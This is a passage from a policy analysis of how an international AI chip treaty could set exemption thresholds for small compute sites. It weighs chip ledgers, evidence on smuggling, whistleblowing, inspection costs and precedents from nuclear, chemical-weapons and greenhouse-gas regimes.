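The register and the records of production, trade and scrapping give the inspectorate every figure except the number of exempt chips and the unexplained balance. If small sites report nothing, the inspectorate can work out only the sum of those two, and the government can attribute as much of that sum as it likes to small sites.

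Suppose a country has imported 10,000 accelerators, and at first the inspectorate can account for all of them. Then one large operator's inventory falls by 40. The operator says it sold five servers, with eight accelerators each, to five small companies. Three of the sales were real, but the other two servers went to a secret project.

| Ledger line | Before | Afterwards, with small buyers fully exempt | Afterwards, with a duty to register sales |
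|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Declared | 9,500 | 9,460 | 9,460 |
| Exported | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Scrapped | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Exempt | 0 | 40, according to the seller | 24, confirmed by three buyers |
| Unexplained balance | 0 | Anything from 0 to 40 | 16 |

With a full exemption, the operator's story is lawful and nobody can test it. The operator can produce five invoices, but the buyers have no duty to answer questions. With a duty to register, the seller files the serial numbers with each buyer's name and address, and each buyer must confirm receipt. Two of the five confirmations never arrive. Without inspecting any small company, the inspectorate now knows that 16 accelerators are missing, which ones they are and who had them last.

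The seller could invent two shell companies to confirm the sales. That takes more work and puts names and addresses on file, and an analyst may notice that several buyers share a director or a mailbox. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, has proposed a similar duty for US export controls, under which owners would give notice of exports, re-exports and transfers of ownership.

Koopmanschap and Barten think new chips can be tracked largely regardless of the reporting threshold, since inspectors can start at the factory whatever the size of the destination. But their scheme sends every new chip to a monitored site and presumes against transfers to anywhere else, and an exemption for small sites would allow those transfers. Baker and colleagues would check the location and owner of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, and they suggest that users of small quantities could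 perhaps be exempt. A drafter who adopts this suggestion should exempt small users from the checks but still record what they buy. Otherwise, an owner with missing chips can say they went to a small user.

### Where the entries come from

The ledger naturally starts with the chipmaker's serial numbers, but the chipmaker often doesn't know where its products end up. Nvidia sells most of its data-center chips through distributors, server builders, cloud companies and regional partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. Individual accelerators become much harder to trace after they leave a factory inside complete servers. The server maker should therefore record which accelerators went into each server and who ordered it. Smugglers have removed accelerators from servers after an inspection, and inspectors who return can detect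 this by checking the serial numbers inside each server against that record, rather than just counting servers.

Chips waiting for installation can look like missing chips. By the earlier estimate, a delay of one quarter between delivery and use leaves about 4 million H100-equivalents idle worldwide, far more than all small sites are likely to hold. The ledger therefore needs separate entries for distributors and server makers, and everyone has to count their chips on the same date.

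A chip register needs a new entry for each resale and each long lease. *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (Deccan Chronicle, November 2026) reported on a CBS News investigation into US-based companies with Chinese owners, some of which had leased or sold their advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia. A register that recorded only the first buyer would still list those chips in the United States.

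A country could explain missing chips more easily by claiming to have scrapped them than by claiming to have sold them, because scrapping needs no buyer. If 5% of its 100,000 accelerators failed each year, it would scrap 5,000, as many as were missing in the first section's example. Scher and colleagues require certified destruction, which guards against false claims of scrapping if inspectors check the serial numbers of the chips they see destroyed. When a manufacturer takes back a faulty accelerator under warranty and sends a replacement with a new serial number, the ledger also has to show both movements. Otherwise, the replacement would be a working chip missing from the records.

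Chips bought before the agreement are the hardest to record in the ledger. Baker and colleagues call them a challenge but think inspectors could perhaps verify the locations and owners of many of them retroactively. Any error in the first count stays in the ledger until the chips wear out. An error of 1% in the world total could be as large as the combined total of all sites with fewer than 16 H100-equivalents. A government that expects an agreement also has a reason to buy chips and hide them before the first count, and those chips would be the newest and fastest.

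The inspectorate could reduce the error by comparing past sales records with the first declarations and by promising not to punish owners who come forward late. Nuclear inspectors tolerate small discrepancies at plants that handle plutonium as powder or liquid, because nobody can measure it perfectly. But people can count accelerators one by one, so a ledger with good serial numbers should eventually account for every chip, and a gap of 16 would justify a follow-up call.

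### What smuggling into China shows

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the results show how easily chips drop out of a ledger when they are resold. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by the Georgetown research centre CSET, cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner doesn't name the source, but it is probably Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), whose central estimate is 466,000 chips, with a 90% confidence interval from 211,000 to 1,086,000. Many of those chips were newer models, so they amount to about 660,000 H100-equivalents. The figure Tavenner cites is also close to an earlier estimate of 452,000 by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, but that estimate is in H100-equivalents and corresponds to 378,000 chips.

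Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, about 157,000, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators detect around a quarter of the trade, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave about 700,000. It is encouraging that the two estimates roughly agree, but the detection rate is a guess, and a rate of 10% would imply a far larger total than a rate of 80%.

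Even the low end of the range, about 290,000 H100-equivalents, slightly exceeds the earlier high estimate for all ordinary sites with fewer than 16. Smugglers moved these chips despite export controls, customs checks and the threat of prison. In October 2026, for instance, the US Department of Justice announced charges against a technology company's owner over servers allegedly bound for China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026).

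Most losses seem to happen when chips change hands. In the interview with Tavenner, CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each transaction gives someone a chance to divert it. The seller's checks may also depend on the size of the order. One broker's $120 million order was big enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff, who wanted to see the equipment properly installed. A broker who split the order among many buyers might have avoided the visit, and a treaty that exempted small buyers would make splitting orders more tempting.

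The best real example of chips that are unaccounted for is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 of them, according to a Bloomberg investigation quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia had catalogued Megaspeed equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The other 50,000 might have been in storage, in transit, sold or smuggled, and Epoch AI's model allows that none reached China. Nvidia has said it found no evidence of diversion. Under a treaty that exempted sites with up to 16 chips, Megaspeed could say it had sold all 50,000 to small customers. It would need at least 3,125 such customers, which is hard to believe, but it would need only 32 to explain 500 missing chips the same way.

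Nvidia said it had cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* that Bloomberg found $787m of later imports. A chipmaker that has stopped direct sales may not know what its distributors and server builders are still selling. An inspectorate should compare the chipmaker's list with customs records from the buyer's country and investigate any discrepancies.

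Two countries' customs records can also differ. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this gap as consistent with smuggling. Part of the gap may instead come from free-trade zones, where goods do not legally count as imports, as The Next Web (2026) explains in its report on 72 servers that Malaysian customs seized. A shipment that only passes through such a zone might therefore be missing from Malaysia's figures without anyone lying. A treaty's ledger should track serial numbers through these zones, whether or not customs counts the goods as imports.

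The smuggling evidence is much less informative about small sites themselves. By Epoch AI's count, two cases, Megaspeed and a group of employees at the server maker Supermicro, account for more than four fifths of the allegedly diverted or missing chips. That could mean most chips are smuggled in large lots, or that investigators rarely notice small ones. Reporters in China found dozens of dealers, many of whom had only dozens of chips to sell each month. CNAS found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. Those that gave a quantity averaged around 1,200 chips for complete servers and 400 for separate cards, though CNAS considers these figures patchy and probably unreliable.

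Under export controls, Chinese dealers have no duty to keep records for Washington and no reason to hide their sales, because selling restricted chips is legal inside China. If China joined a treaty, its own law would require the records. A ledger of chips would still not detect remote rental, because no chip moves. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled chips and chips abroad that are used remotely together make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

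### What a scattered operation exposes

Splitting chips among many rooms makes each room harder to detect but creates more paperwork. If the 5,000 missing accelerators from the first section's example were kept 16 to a room, an organizer would have to run 313 rooms, most of them leased, whereas one warehouse would need a single set of contracts.

Public purchasing records can reveal chip purchases too small to find by satellite. C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. The chips were part of larger contracts and came through companies without the proper credentials. C4ADS also used trade data to identify 50 shipments diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million. These searches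 catch only buyers who publish what they buy and name the chips, so a secret project would not appear unless someone made a mistake.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that investigators use financial intelligence to look for chip rentals and hiring, and run sting operations against chip owners willing to sell or rent to covert projects. Stings are well suited to projects scattered across small sites, because an organizer who needs hundreds of small lots of chips has to approach many sellers, any of whom could be an investigator.

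Training across many rooms also produces traffic that a single building would keep on its internal network. If the rooms exchanged updates at regular intervals, as the participants in the Covenant-72B run did, a network operator might notice a few hundred addresses sending data on the same schedule, though the organizer could encrypt the data and vary the timing. Rooms that only ran finished models would not produce this pattern.

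The greatest risk to someone hiding AI development is probably that a person who knows about it will report it. Baker and colleagues argue that inspections and satellite images work poorly when the development is split over many small clusters, but that whistleblower programmes could still work. They list researchers, maintenance and security staff, suppliers, and employees in finance, procurement and legal departments among the people who might know about undeclared computing.

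A simple calculation shows how much the numbers could matter. If each of *n* people who know about a breach has an independent chance *p* of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is:

chance of a report = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose *p* is 0.5%. If 60 people know about the warehouse, the chance of a report is 26%. If two people in each of the 313 rooms know, that makes 626 people, and the chance rises to 96%.

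But the people in the rooms may not know that the rooms work together. A technician who looks after 16 H100s in a rented office sees an ordinary small installation, which is legal under an exemption. Only the organizers need to know, and if there are 20 of them, the chance of a report falls to about 10%, lower than for the warehouse. This estimate is also generous because it assumes that each person decides independently whether to report, while an organizer picks loyal people and watches them.

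A full exemption hides chips and also makes whistleblowers less useful. Baker and colleagues want employees to compare what they know with what their employer has declared, so that even someone who has never heard of a violation can spot a false declaration. An exempt site has no declaration to check. If every site had to declare its chips, a technician at an undeclared site could look up the address, find it missing and report a breach without understanding anything else about the project. Even a duty to register sales would help, because the technician could report chips whose serial numbers were registered to a different buyer.

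Rewards and protection would encourage more people to come forward. Baker and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines their information leads to and awarded about $600 million in 2023. They also suggest regular private meetings between inspectors and relevant employees, all of equal length so that an employer cannot tell who reported something. Staff at exempt sites would be hard to include in these meetings because the inspectorate would not know who they were, so an anonymous channel open to anyone is more practical for them.

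### When the state is the violator

These methods work best against a company that is hiding chips from its government. A government that is breaking the agreement can house the chips in its own barracks and ministries, which leaves no leases for inspectors to find. It can staff the project with people whose jobs already require secrecy, and prosecute an informant as a traitor. It can also order 300 clinics to confirm falsely that they bought eight accelerators each. The ledger would then balance, and inspectors would have to visit some of the clinics to discover that the chips weren't there.

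Baker and colleagues accept that a state might defeat whistleblower programmes by using a small, well-vetted group and dividing the work so that few people understand it. For now, the large teams that develop advanced models make this somewhat harder. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. But a project that copies published methods needs fewer people than one that invents them, and AI systems can do a growing part of the work. Running existing models in exempt rooms might take only a few technicians.

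*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that world leaders publicly declare covert AI development a serious offence even when a superior orders it. That would give an official some legal ground for refusing, at least in a country whose courts would uphold the refusal. In other countries, the evidence would have to come from outside the country. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. The inspectorate in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would likewise rely mainly on information from the parties. It could follow up a tip with a challenge inspection, but only if the treaty allowed one at an exempt address.

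Foreign sales records are the hardest part of the ledger for a violating government to falsify. If it imports accelerators, the foreign chipmaker, server maker and customs office each have their own record of the shipments. If it makes accelerators at home, it also controls the sales records, so inspectors need to count the chips at the factory. The narrow supply chain makes this feasible, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret plant would currently be too large and complex to build.

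## Setting the threshold: inspections saved against compute left unverified

Sales records can show that chips are missing, but inspectors need to visit sites to confirm that the other chips are where their owners say they are. A drafter can use a short calculation to estimate how much of that work each candidate threshold saves and how much compute it leaves unchecked.

### The calculation

The drafter first groups a country's sites by size, using estimates for small sites that nobody has listed. For each group, the drafter then estimates how many person-days a visit takes (one person-day is one inspector's work for one day) and how often inspectors will come. Two sums follow for each candidate threshold:

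workload = total of (person-days per visit × visits per year) for all sites at or above the threshold

unverified compute = total H100-equivalents in all sites below the threshold

Compute is "unverified" here if no inspector visits the site that holds it. This includes sites that declare their chips, although a declaration still has some value.

The table applies this to a hypothetical state with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as Chinese companies had officially bought by the end of 2025. Inspectors visit each site once a year.

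| Number of sites | H100-equivalents at each | H100-equivalents in total | Person-days per visit | Person-days in total | H100-equivalents checked per person-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40,000 | 800,000 | 60 | 1,200 | 667 |
| 100 | 1,200 | 120,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 60,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 20 |
| 5,000 | 4 | 20,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 4 |

Adding up the rows gives the result for each threshold:

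| Exempt sites | Sites visited | Person-days a year | Unverified H100-equivalents | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,120 | 10,200 | 0 | 100% |
| Below 16 | 1,120 | 5,200 | 20,000 | 98% |
| Below 1,000 | 120 | 2,200 | 80,000 | 92% |
| Below 10,000 | 20 | 1,200 | 200,000 | 80% |

Exempting sites below 16 is the best trade-off, since it saves nearly half the work and leaves 2% of the compute unchecked. Raising the threshold from 16 to 1,000 saves another 3,000 person-days but leaves 60,000 more H100-equivalents unchecked. Raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 saves only 1,000 more person-days and leaves another 120,000 H100-equivalents unchecked, which is hard to justify unless the inspectorate is desperately short of staff.

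The invented state has many small sites. By the earlier worldwide estimate, sites below 1,000 hold 2% to 9% of all compute, and sites below 16 hold at most 1.3%. A real country of this size might therefore leave much less compute unverified at the same thresholds, provided nobody was scattering chips on purpose.

### Why 92% can be too little

A threshold of 1,000 gives 92% coverage, but the other 8% is 80,000 H100-equivalents, eight times as many as it takes to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 117 days.

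The percentage can also improve while the danger stays the same. If the 20 largest sites doubled in size, coverage would rise to almost 96%, but 80,000 H100-equivalents would still be unchecked. A country with 50,000 H100-equivalents and only 60% coverage would have 20,000 unchecked, a quarter as many. A coverage rate works well when each missed unit does a small, fixed amount of harm, as with unpaid sales tax, but it is a poor measure here because, as Scher and colleagues argue, the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips.

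A treaty should therefore set a ceiling on the absolute amount of unverified compute. One way to calculate it is:

ceiling = chips needed for a forbidden project ÷ share of exempt chips that a government could divert

Suppose the drafters want to prevent a project that needs 10,000 H100s, and think a government could secretly take over a tenth of the chips in exempt sites. The ceiling on the total number of chips in those sites is then 100,000, and a threshold of 1,000 is acceptable. If the government could take over a fifth, the ceiling falls to 50,000 and the threshold must drop to 16. If it could take over all of them, the ceiling is 10,000, and even exempting only the sites with four chips each would leave 20,000 chips unverified.

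The share is the least certain number in this formula. It is probably low for chips that hospitals and firms use every day, but it could be far above a tenth if the government owns the hospitals or bought the chips for the purpose.

The ceiling also falls as training methods improve. If the number of chips needed for the project falls by two-thirds each year, a ceiling of 100,000 becomes about 33,000 after one year and 11,000 after two. In the invented state, a threshold of 1,000 would fail within the first year and a threshold of 16 within the second. It would therefore be better to write the formula for the ceiling into the treaty and let the inspectorate recalculate the threshold each year.

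### How many visits an inspectorate can make

The work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, is a guide to how much inspectors can do in a year. In 2023 its 3,136 field verifications took 14,302 days, or about 4.6 days each. The IAEA says it has a core group of over 275 inspectors, so each one spends roughly 52 days a year in the field. Preparation, reports and training presumably take up much of the rest of their working time.

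If each inspector spends 52 days in the field, the invented state would need about 196 inspectors with no exemption, 100 with a threshold of 16, 42 with a threshold of 1,000, and 23 with a threshold of 10,000. The IAEA covers some 190 countries with 275 inspectors. Its whole safeguards department has 848 people, or about two other staff for every inspector.

The IAEA's safeguards work cost €190 million in 2023, including €28 million from outside the regular budget. That is about €13,300 per field day, although the money also pays for laboratories, cameras and satellite images. The table applies that rate to each group of sites in the invented state and compares the result with the price of an H100 server, about $31,000 per chip.

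| Sites with | Yearly cost of visits | Cost per H100-equivalent | Compared with the chip's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | €16 million | €20 | Under 0.1% |
| 1,200 | €13 million | €111 | About 0.4% |
| 60 | €40 million | €660 | About 2% |
| 4 | €66 million | €3,300 | Over 10% |

Checking the sites with 60 chips costs about 2% of the chips' price each year. That is a lot for an inspectorate but not absurd for a government that takes the risk seriously. The €66 million for the smallest sites is much harder to defend, because it would pay for four years of visits to the 20 largest.

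**Are the visit times realistic?** The 60 person-days for a site with 40,000 chips may be slightly low by nuclear standards. According to an IAEA publication cited in Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, a full inventory check at a large plant can take up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days, or 70 to 140 person-days. To check every chip at the data center in 60 person-days, each inspector would have to check 667 chips per day. With eight chips in a server, that leaves less than six minutes per server in an eight-hour day.

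Inspectors can avoid most of this by checking a random sample. Baker (the lead author of the 2025 study by Baker and colleagues) gives a formula for the number of chips to examine each year:

chips to examine = *F* × log(1 − *p*) ÷ log(1 − *M* ÷ *N*)

Here *N* is the number of chips on the list, *M* is the number that would have to be missing for a serious violation, *p* is the desired chance of finding at least one of them, and *F* is how many times a year inspectors repeat the check. If 400 of the 40,000 chips listed at a site are missing, inspectors who check about 230 have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. If one of the 60 chips listed at a smaller site is missing, they must check 54 to have the same chance of finding it. Sampling therefore saves much less work at small sites than at large ones, so small sites take far more work per chip to check.

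Baker used the formula to compare data center inspections with nuclear ones. If a violation takes between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, and the world has 2.5 billion, inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detection. By Baker's estimate, the IAEA examines about 165,000 items a year, including seals. Baker also estimated that interruptions from chip inspections would cost 0.006% of the world's economic output, compared with 0.002% for nuclear inspections. Baker describes these figures as rough approximations, and they rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as AI chips producing the entire world's output.

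The comparison is even more favorable with today's stock of roughly 30 million H100-equivalents, which is about one-eightieth of Baker's 2.5 billion chips. If each H100-equivalent counts as one chip, inspectors need to examine about 6,900 chips a year to detect a violation involving 10,000, and 690 to detect one involving 100,000. But detecting 1,000 missing chips takes 69,000 checks, and detecting 100 takes 690,000.

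Baker's comparison of 2,900 IAEA inspections a year with 100 to 1,000 large data centers suggests that inspectors could cover the large sites, but it gives less support for a low threshold. Visiting each of the 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts estimated earlier once a year would take 3 to 10 times as many inspections as the IAEA makes. The formula also assumes that inspectors can draw any chip from the list, but chips in exempt sites are not on it, so no amount of sampling will find a problem there.

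**The budget can decide the number of visits.** The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, or OPCW (2025), approved 210 inspections of chemical industry sites for 2026 and 241 for 2027. India (2025) pointed out that 241 had been normal before the pandemic and asked the OPCW to ensure that it carried out that many in 2027. In an earlier statement on the draft budget, India had argued that the OPCW could afford 241 in 2026 too, even with no increase in cash terms. The plan for 2026 was still 31 visits lower, although the chemical plants hadn't become any safer. OPCW members also called on 32 countries to pay overdue contributions, so the organisation may not receive all the money in an approved budget.

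The OPCW set aside €33.2 million for verification in 2026. Dividing this by 210 industry visits gives about €158,000 per visit, more than twice the IAEA's average of about €61,000 per verification. The OPCW figure is too high, because the same budget also pays for inspections of chemical weapons and the plants that made them. Even so, a short visit to a small site may not be cheap.

Nuclear inspectors face similar pressure on their resources. The IAEA carried out over 3,150 verifications at more than 1,380 facilities and other locations in 2024 (IAEA), and nearly 3,000 verifications in 2025 (Xinhua, *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility*, 2026). The amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities keep rising, and the head of safeguards expects the workload to keep growing (IAEA). Staff told Di Sario (*Inside the IAEA, where the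 world's nuclear order is secured*, 2026) that funding had fallen in real terms because budgets were flat while prices rose. The director general's chief of cabinet complained that inspectors are expected to fly for ten hours in economy class and then inspect a nuclear plant.

Even a well-funded inspectorate can't grow quickly. In the year to June 2025, 11 new inspectors finished the IAEA's six-month introductory course, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Going from 42 inspectors to 100 would take six courses of that size. A treaty could start with a high threshold and lower it on fixed dates as new inspectors qualify, but each delay would give governments time to hide chips in sites not yet on the list.

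Besides size, the IAEA considers how a country could obtain material for a weapon and estimates how long each route would take. It puts more effort into the quicker routes and the most sensitive material. A chip inspectorate could set its priorities in a similar way. It should visit a room with 60 accelerators and a fast fibre link to ten other rooms before an isolated room with 200. But it can only compare the two if their operators have declared their chips and connections.

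Declarations also take work, mostly for national authorities. In Britain, the office that collects declarations under the chemical weapons treaty deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. In the invented state, a declaration threshold of 16 would require declarations from 1,120 sites, about three times as many, and having no threshold would require them from 6,120. A modest office could handle 1,120 sites, so a shortage of inspectors is a poor reason to raise the declaration threshold as well.

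### Which assumption decides the result

Suppose a drafter can leave at most 100,000 H100-equivalents unverified and the inspectorate can spare 50 inspectors, or 2,600 person-days a year. In the invented state, only the threshold of 1,000 satisfies both limits. A threshold of 16 requires too many person-days, and one of 10,000 leaves too much compute unverified.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

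| Assumption | Threshold of 1,000: person-days and unverified compute | Threshold of 16: person-days and unverified compute | Threshold that satisfies both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 2,200 and 80,000 | 5,200 and 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Visits to sites with 60 take 1 day, not 3 | 2,200 and 80,000 | 3,200 and 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Visits to the largest sites take 90 days, not 60 | 2,800 and 80,000 | 5,800 and 20,000 | None |
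| Twice as many sites with 4 | 2,200 and 100,000 | 5,200 and 40,000 | 1,000, with no margin |
| Twice as many sites with 60 | 2,200 and 140,000 | 8,200 and 20,000 | None |

Two changes would each leave the drafter without a workable threshold. If visits to the largest sites take 90 days, adding four inspectors solves the problem. If there are twice as many sites with 60 chips, the threshold has to fall to 16, and the inspectorate needs 158 inspectors instead of 50.

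The number of mid-sized sites is therefore the assumption most worth checking, and one of the least certain. In a country with a million H100-equivalents, the earlier range implies that sites below 1,000 H100-equivalents hold 20,000 to 90,000 of them in total. A threshold of 1,000 would therefore stay within a ceiling of 100,000 across the whole range, but would stay within a ceiling of 50,000 only toward the low end. Drafters would learn more from asking server makers how many customers bought between 3 and 100 servers than from timing practice inspections.

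Visit times for the smallest sites make no difference here, because neither threshold includes those sites. They would matter only if the ceiling were below 20,000.

### A precedent from greenhouse gases

The closest precedent with worked-out numbers comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). When it proposed a national system for reporting greenhouse gas emissions in 2009, it compared four thresholds, measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide or the equivalent amount of other gases. The table gives its estimates in round numbers.

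| Yearly emissions that trigger a report | Facilities that report | Share of US emissions that these facilities emit directly |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tonnes | 6,600 | A little over 50% |
| 25,000 tonnes | 13,000 | About 55% |
| 10,000 tonnes | 21,000 | About 56% |
| 1,000 tonnes | 60,000 | About 56% |

The EPA chose a threshold of 25,000 tonnes. Lowering it from 100,000 doubled the number of facilities covered, but it also added a useful amount of emissions and many plants in industries that the higher threshold largely missed. Lowering it further to 1,000 would have more than quadrupled the number of facilities again while adding only about one percentage point of emissions coverage. The 25,000-tonne threshold also matched rules that some companies already followed, such as California's.

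The system as a whole covers 85% to 90% of US emissions, compared with 55% for the facilities' own emissions, mostly because fuel suppliers also have to report. Drivers and households don't report, but the EPA can roughly estimate their carbon dioxide emissions from the amount of petrol and gas that suppliers sell. Chip sales records could similarly help inspectors estimate the computing power at small sites, at least until buyers resell the chips.

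A register can lose political support even when its threshold works well. Reporting to the EPA has continued for more than a decade, but in September 2025 the agency proposed ending it for most kinds of facility and suspending it for much of the oil and gas industry until 2034, citing the cost to business.

The analogy fails when it comes to cheating. The EPA assumed that a facility just below its threshold was simply a small facility, whereas Wasil and colleagues assume that one party is trying to hide data centers or training runs. A cement works can't divide its kiln to avoid a report, and would gain little if it could, but a government can spread 640 accelerators over forty rooms in a few days, and its whole purpose might be to stay hidden.

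The two kinds of gap also do different harm. If the EPA misses 1% of emissions, its national total is off by about 1%, and analysts can correct for that. But inspectors who miss 1% of the invented state's compute may have missed an entire project with 10,000 chips. The EPA stopped at 25,000 tonnes because the last percentage point of emissions was hardly worth collecting. Its method of comparing thresholds also works for AI chips, but its reason for stopping there doesn't, because the last percentage point of compute might matter most.

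### Cut-off sampling

Statisticians call this practice cut-off sampling. A survey covers units above a certain size and excludes the rest. Many national statistics offices use it in business surveys, where thousands of tiny firms account for little of an industry's output. The office measures the large firms, assumes that the small ones still have the same share of the total as in the last full count, and scales up the result to cover the whole industry.

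This introduces a bias, an error that doesn't shrink as the survey grows. A larger random sample would usually bring the estimate closer to the truth, but with a cut-off, the office learns nothing about the small firms however many large ones it questions. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on the accuracy of the assumed share.

For chips, the bias can move the estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a full count of the invented state finds that sites below 1,000 hold 8% of all compute, or 80,000 H100-equivalents. The next year, the government secretly moves 24,000 from its largest sites into small ones. Inspectors now find 896,000 in the large sites and assume this is still 92% of the total. They calculate a total of about 974,000, with about 78,000 in small sites, which is 2,000 less than the year before. The small sites actually hold 104,000.

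A statistics office can accept this risk because small bakeries don't coordinate to mislead it. An inspectorate could avoid the largest errors by comparing its estimate with the chip ledger, which would still list a million chips in the country. It should also assume that a government could exploit the uncertainty about exempt compute. If exempt sites could hold anything from 60,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a government has room to hide 40,000. The inspectorate should therefore compare the upper estimate with the ceiling. Visiting even a few small sites at random would narrow the range.

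### What a visit costs a small operator

Inspection takes far more time per chip at a small site. In the invented state, a site with four chips takes a quarter of a person-day per chip, about 170 times as much as a site with 40,000. Inspection is also harder on the owner of a small site. A large data center has security staff and lawyers who regularly deal with visitors, but a dental-imaging company with one server may have to take its only technician off other work for the day.

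Lost computing time is probably a minor part of the cost. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, shutting down an eight-chip server for a day costs less than $400. Paperwork could cost more. The EPA expected its 2009 proposal to cost business about $160 million in the first year, or about $12,000 per facility. That is little for an oil refinery, but it is about 5% of the price of an eight-chip server. Listing serial numbers should cost much less than measuring emissions, provided that the treaty requires little else.

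The register itself would also pose a greater risk to small operators, because it would list the addresses of thousands of lightly guarded rooms, each with a machine worth as much as a house and chips that a thief could carry away. The IAEA keeps its more sensitive safeguards information on systems not connected to the internet and gives staff access only to what they need. A chip register would need at least that much protection. A threshold below one or two H100-equivalents would also require inspectors to enter people's homes.

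Small sites can still be inspected. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act requires companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals to supply information and admit inspectors. But that law covers a limited number of dangerous substances, whereas thousands of ordinary firms may soon want an AI server.

### Firms that stop just short of the line

When crossing a threshold brings costs, some firms stay just under it, which economists call bunching. In France, many labour rules start to apply at 50 employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50. British businesses bunch just below the turnover at which they must register for value-added tax.

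The drop in the number of French firms at 50 employees is smaller in payroll records than in the figures that firms give the tax authorities, so some firms may be under-reporting their headcount rather than actually staying small. An inspectorate should likewise expect some owners to buy fewer chips and others to find reasons not to count chips they have.

Bunching could push unverified compute in the invented state above the ceiling, even with a threshold of 1,000. The 100 sites with 1,200 chips each need to shed only 201 to escape inspection. If a quarter of them did, and sold the surplus to other exempt sites, another 30,000 H100-equivalents would go unverified. That would bring the total to 110,000, even if nobody had broken a rule or meant any harm.

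A lower threshold would prevent most of this without adding inspection work. The invented state has no sites with between 60 and 1,200 chips, so a threshold of 100 exempts the same sites as one of 1,000 and requires the same 2,200 person-days of inspection. But a site with 1,200 chips would have to give up more than 90% of them to get below 100, and few owners would do that to avoid a ten-day visit. A real country will have some sites in between, so the lower threshold will require some extra visits. It should still be set just above a common site size rather than just below one, so that few sites can drop below it. The drawback is that sites with 60 chips that grow by 50% a year would pass 100 within two years and add 3,000 person-days to the workload.

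Bunching is also harder to detect under a full exemption. Researchers could see it in France because they had records for firms on both sides of the threshold. A register that lists only sites above the threshold would show only a shortage of sites just above it, and inspectors couldn't tell whether the missing sites had shrunk, split up or never existed.

Under the EPA's system, a facility whose emissions drop below 25,000 tonnes must keep reporting until they have stayed below that level for five years in a row, or below 15,000 tonnes for three. Under a similar rule in a chip treaty, the site from the first section that sold 30 of its 520 chips would stay on the register.

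## Lighter duties for small sites in place of full exemption

A treaty can impose duties on small sites without requiring inspections of all of them. It might require owners to register their chips, confirm the number once a year, or accept occasional inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention has applied lighter duties to thousands of chemical plants for decades, and the nuclear safeguards system has done the same for countries with very little nuclear material.

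### Ordinary chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention puts the chemicals it controls on three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other poisons with little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that could go into weapons but also have some civilian uses, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk. The treaty also covers ordinary plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making ingredients for weapons.

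For most of these chemicals, a plant must declare itself if it exceeds one threshold, and it is open to routine inspection only if it exceeds a higher one. The yearly amounts below come from the treaty text, in *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VII* and *Part IX* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site and a copy of *Part VIII* kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

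| Chemical | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, most tightly controlled | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, ingredients | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

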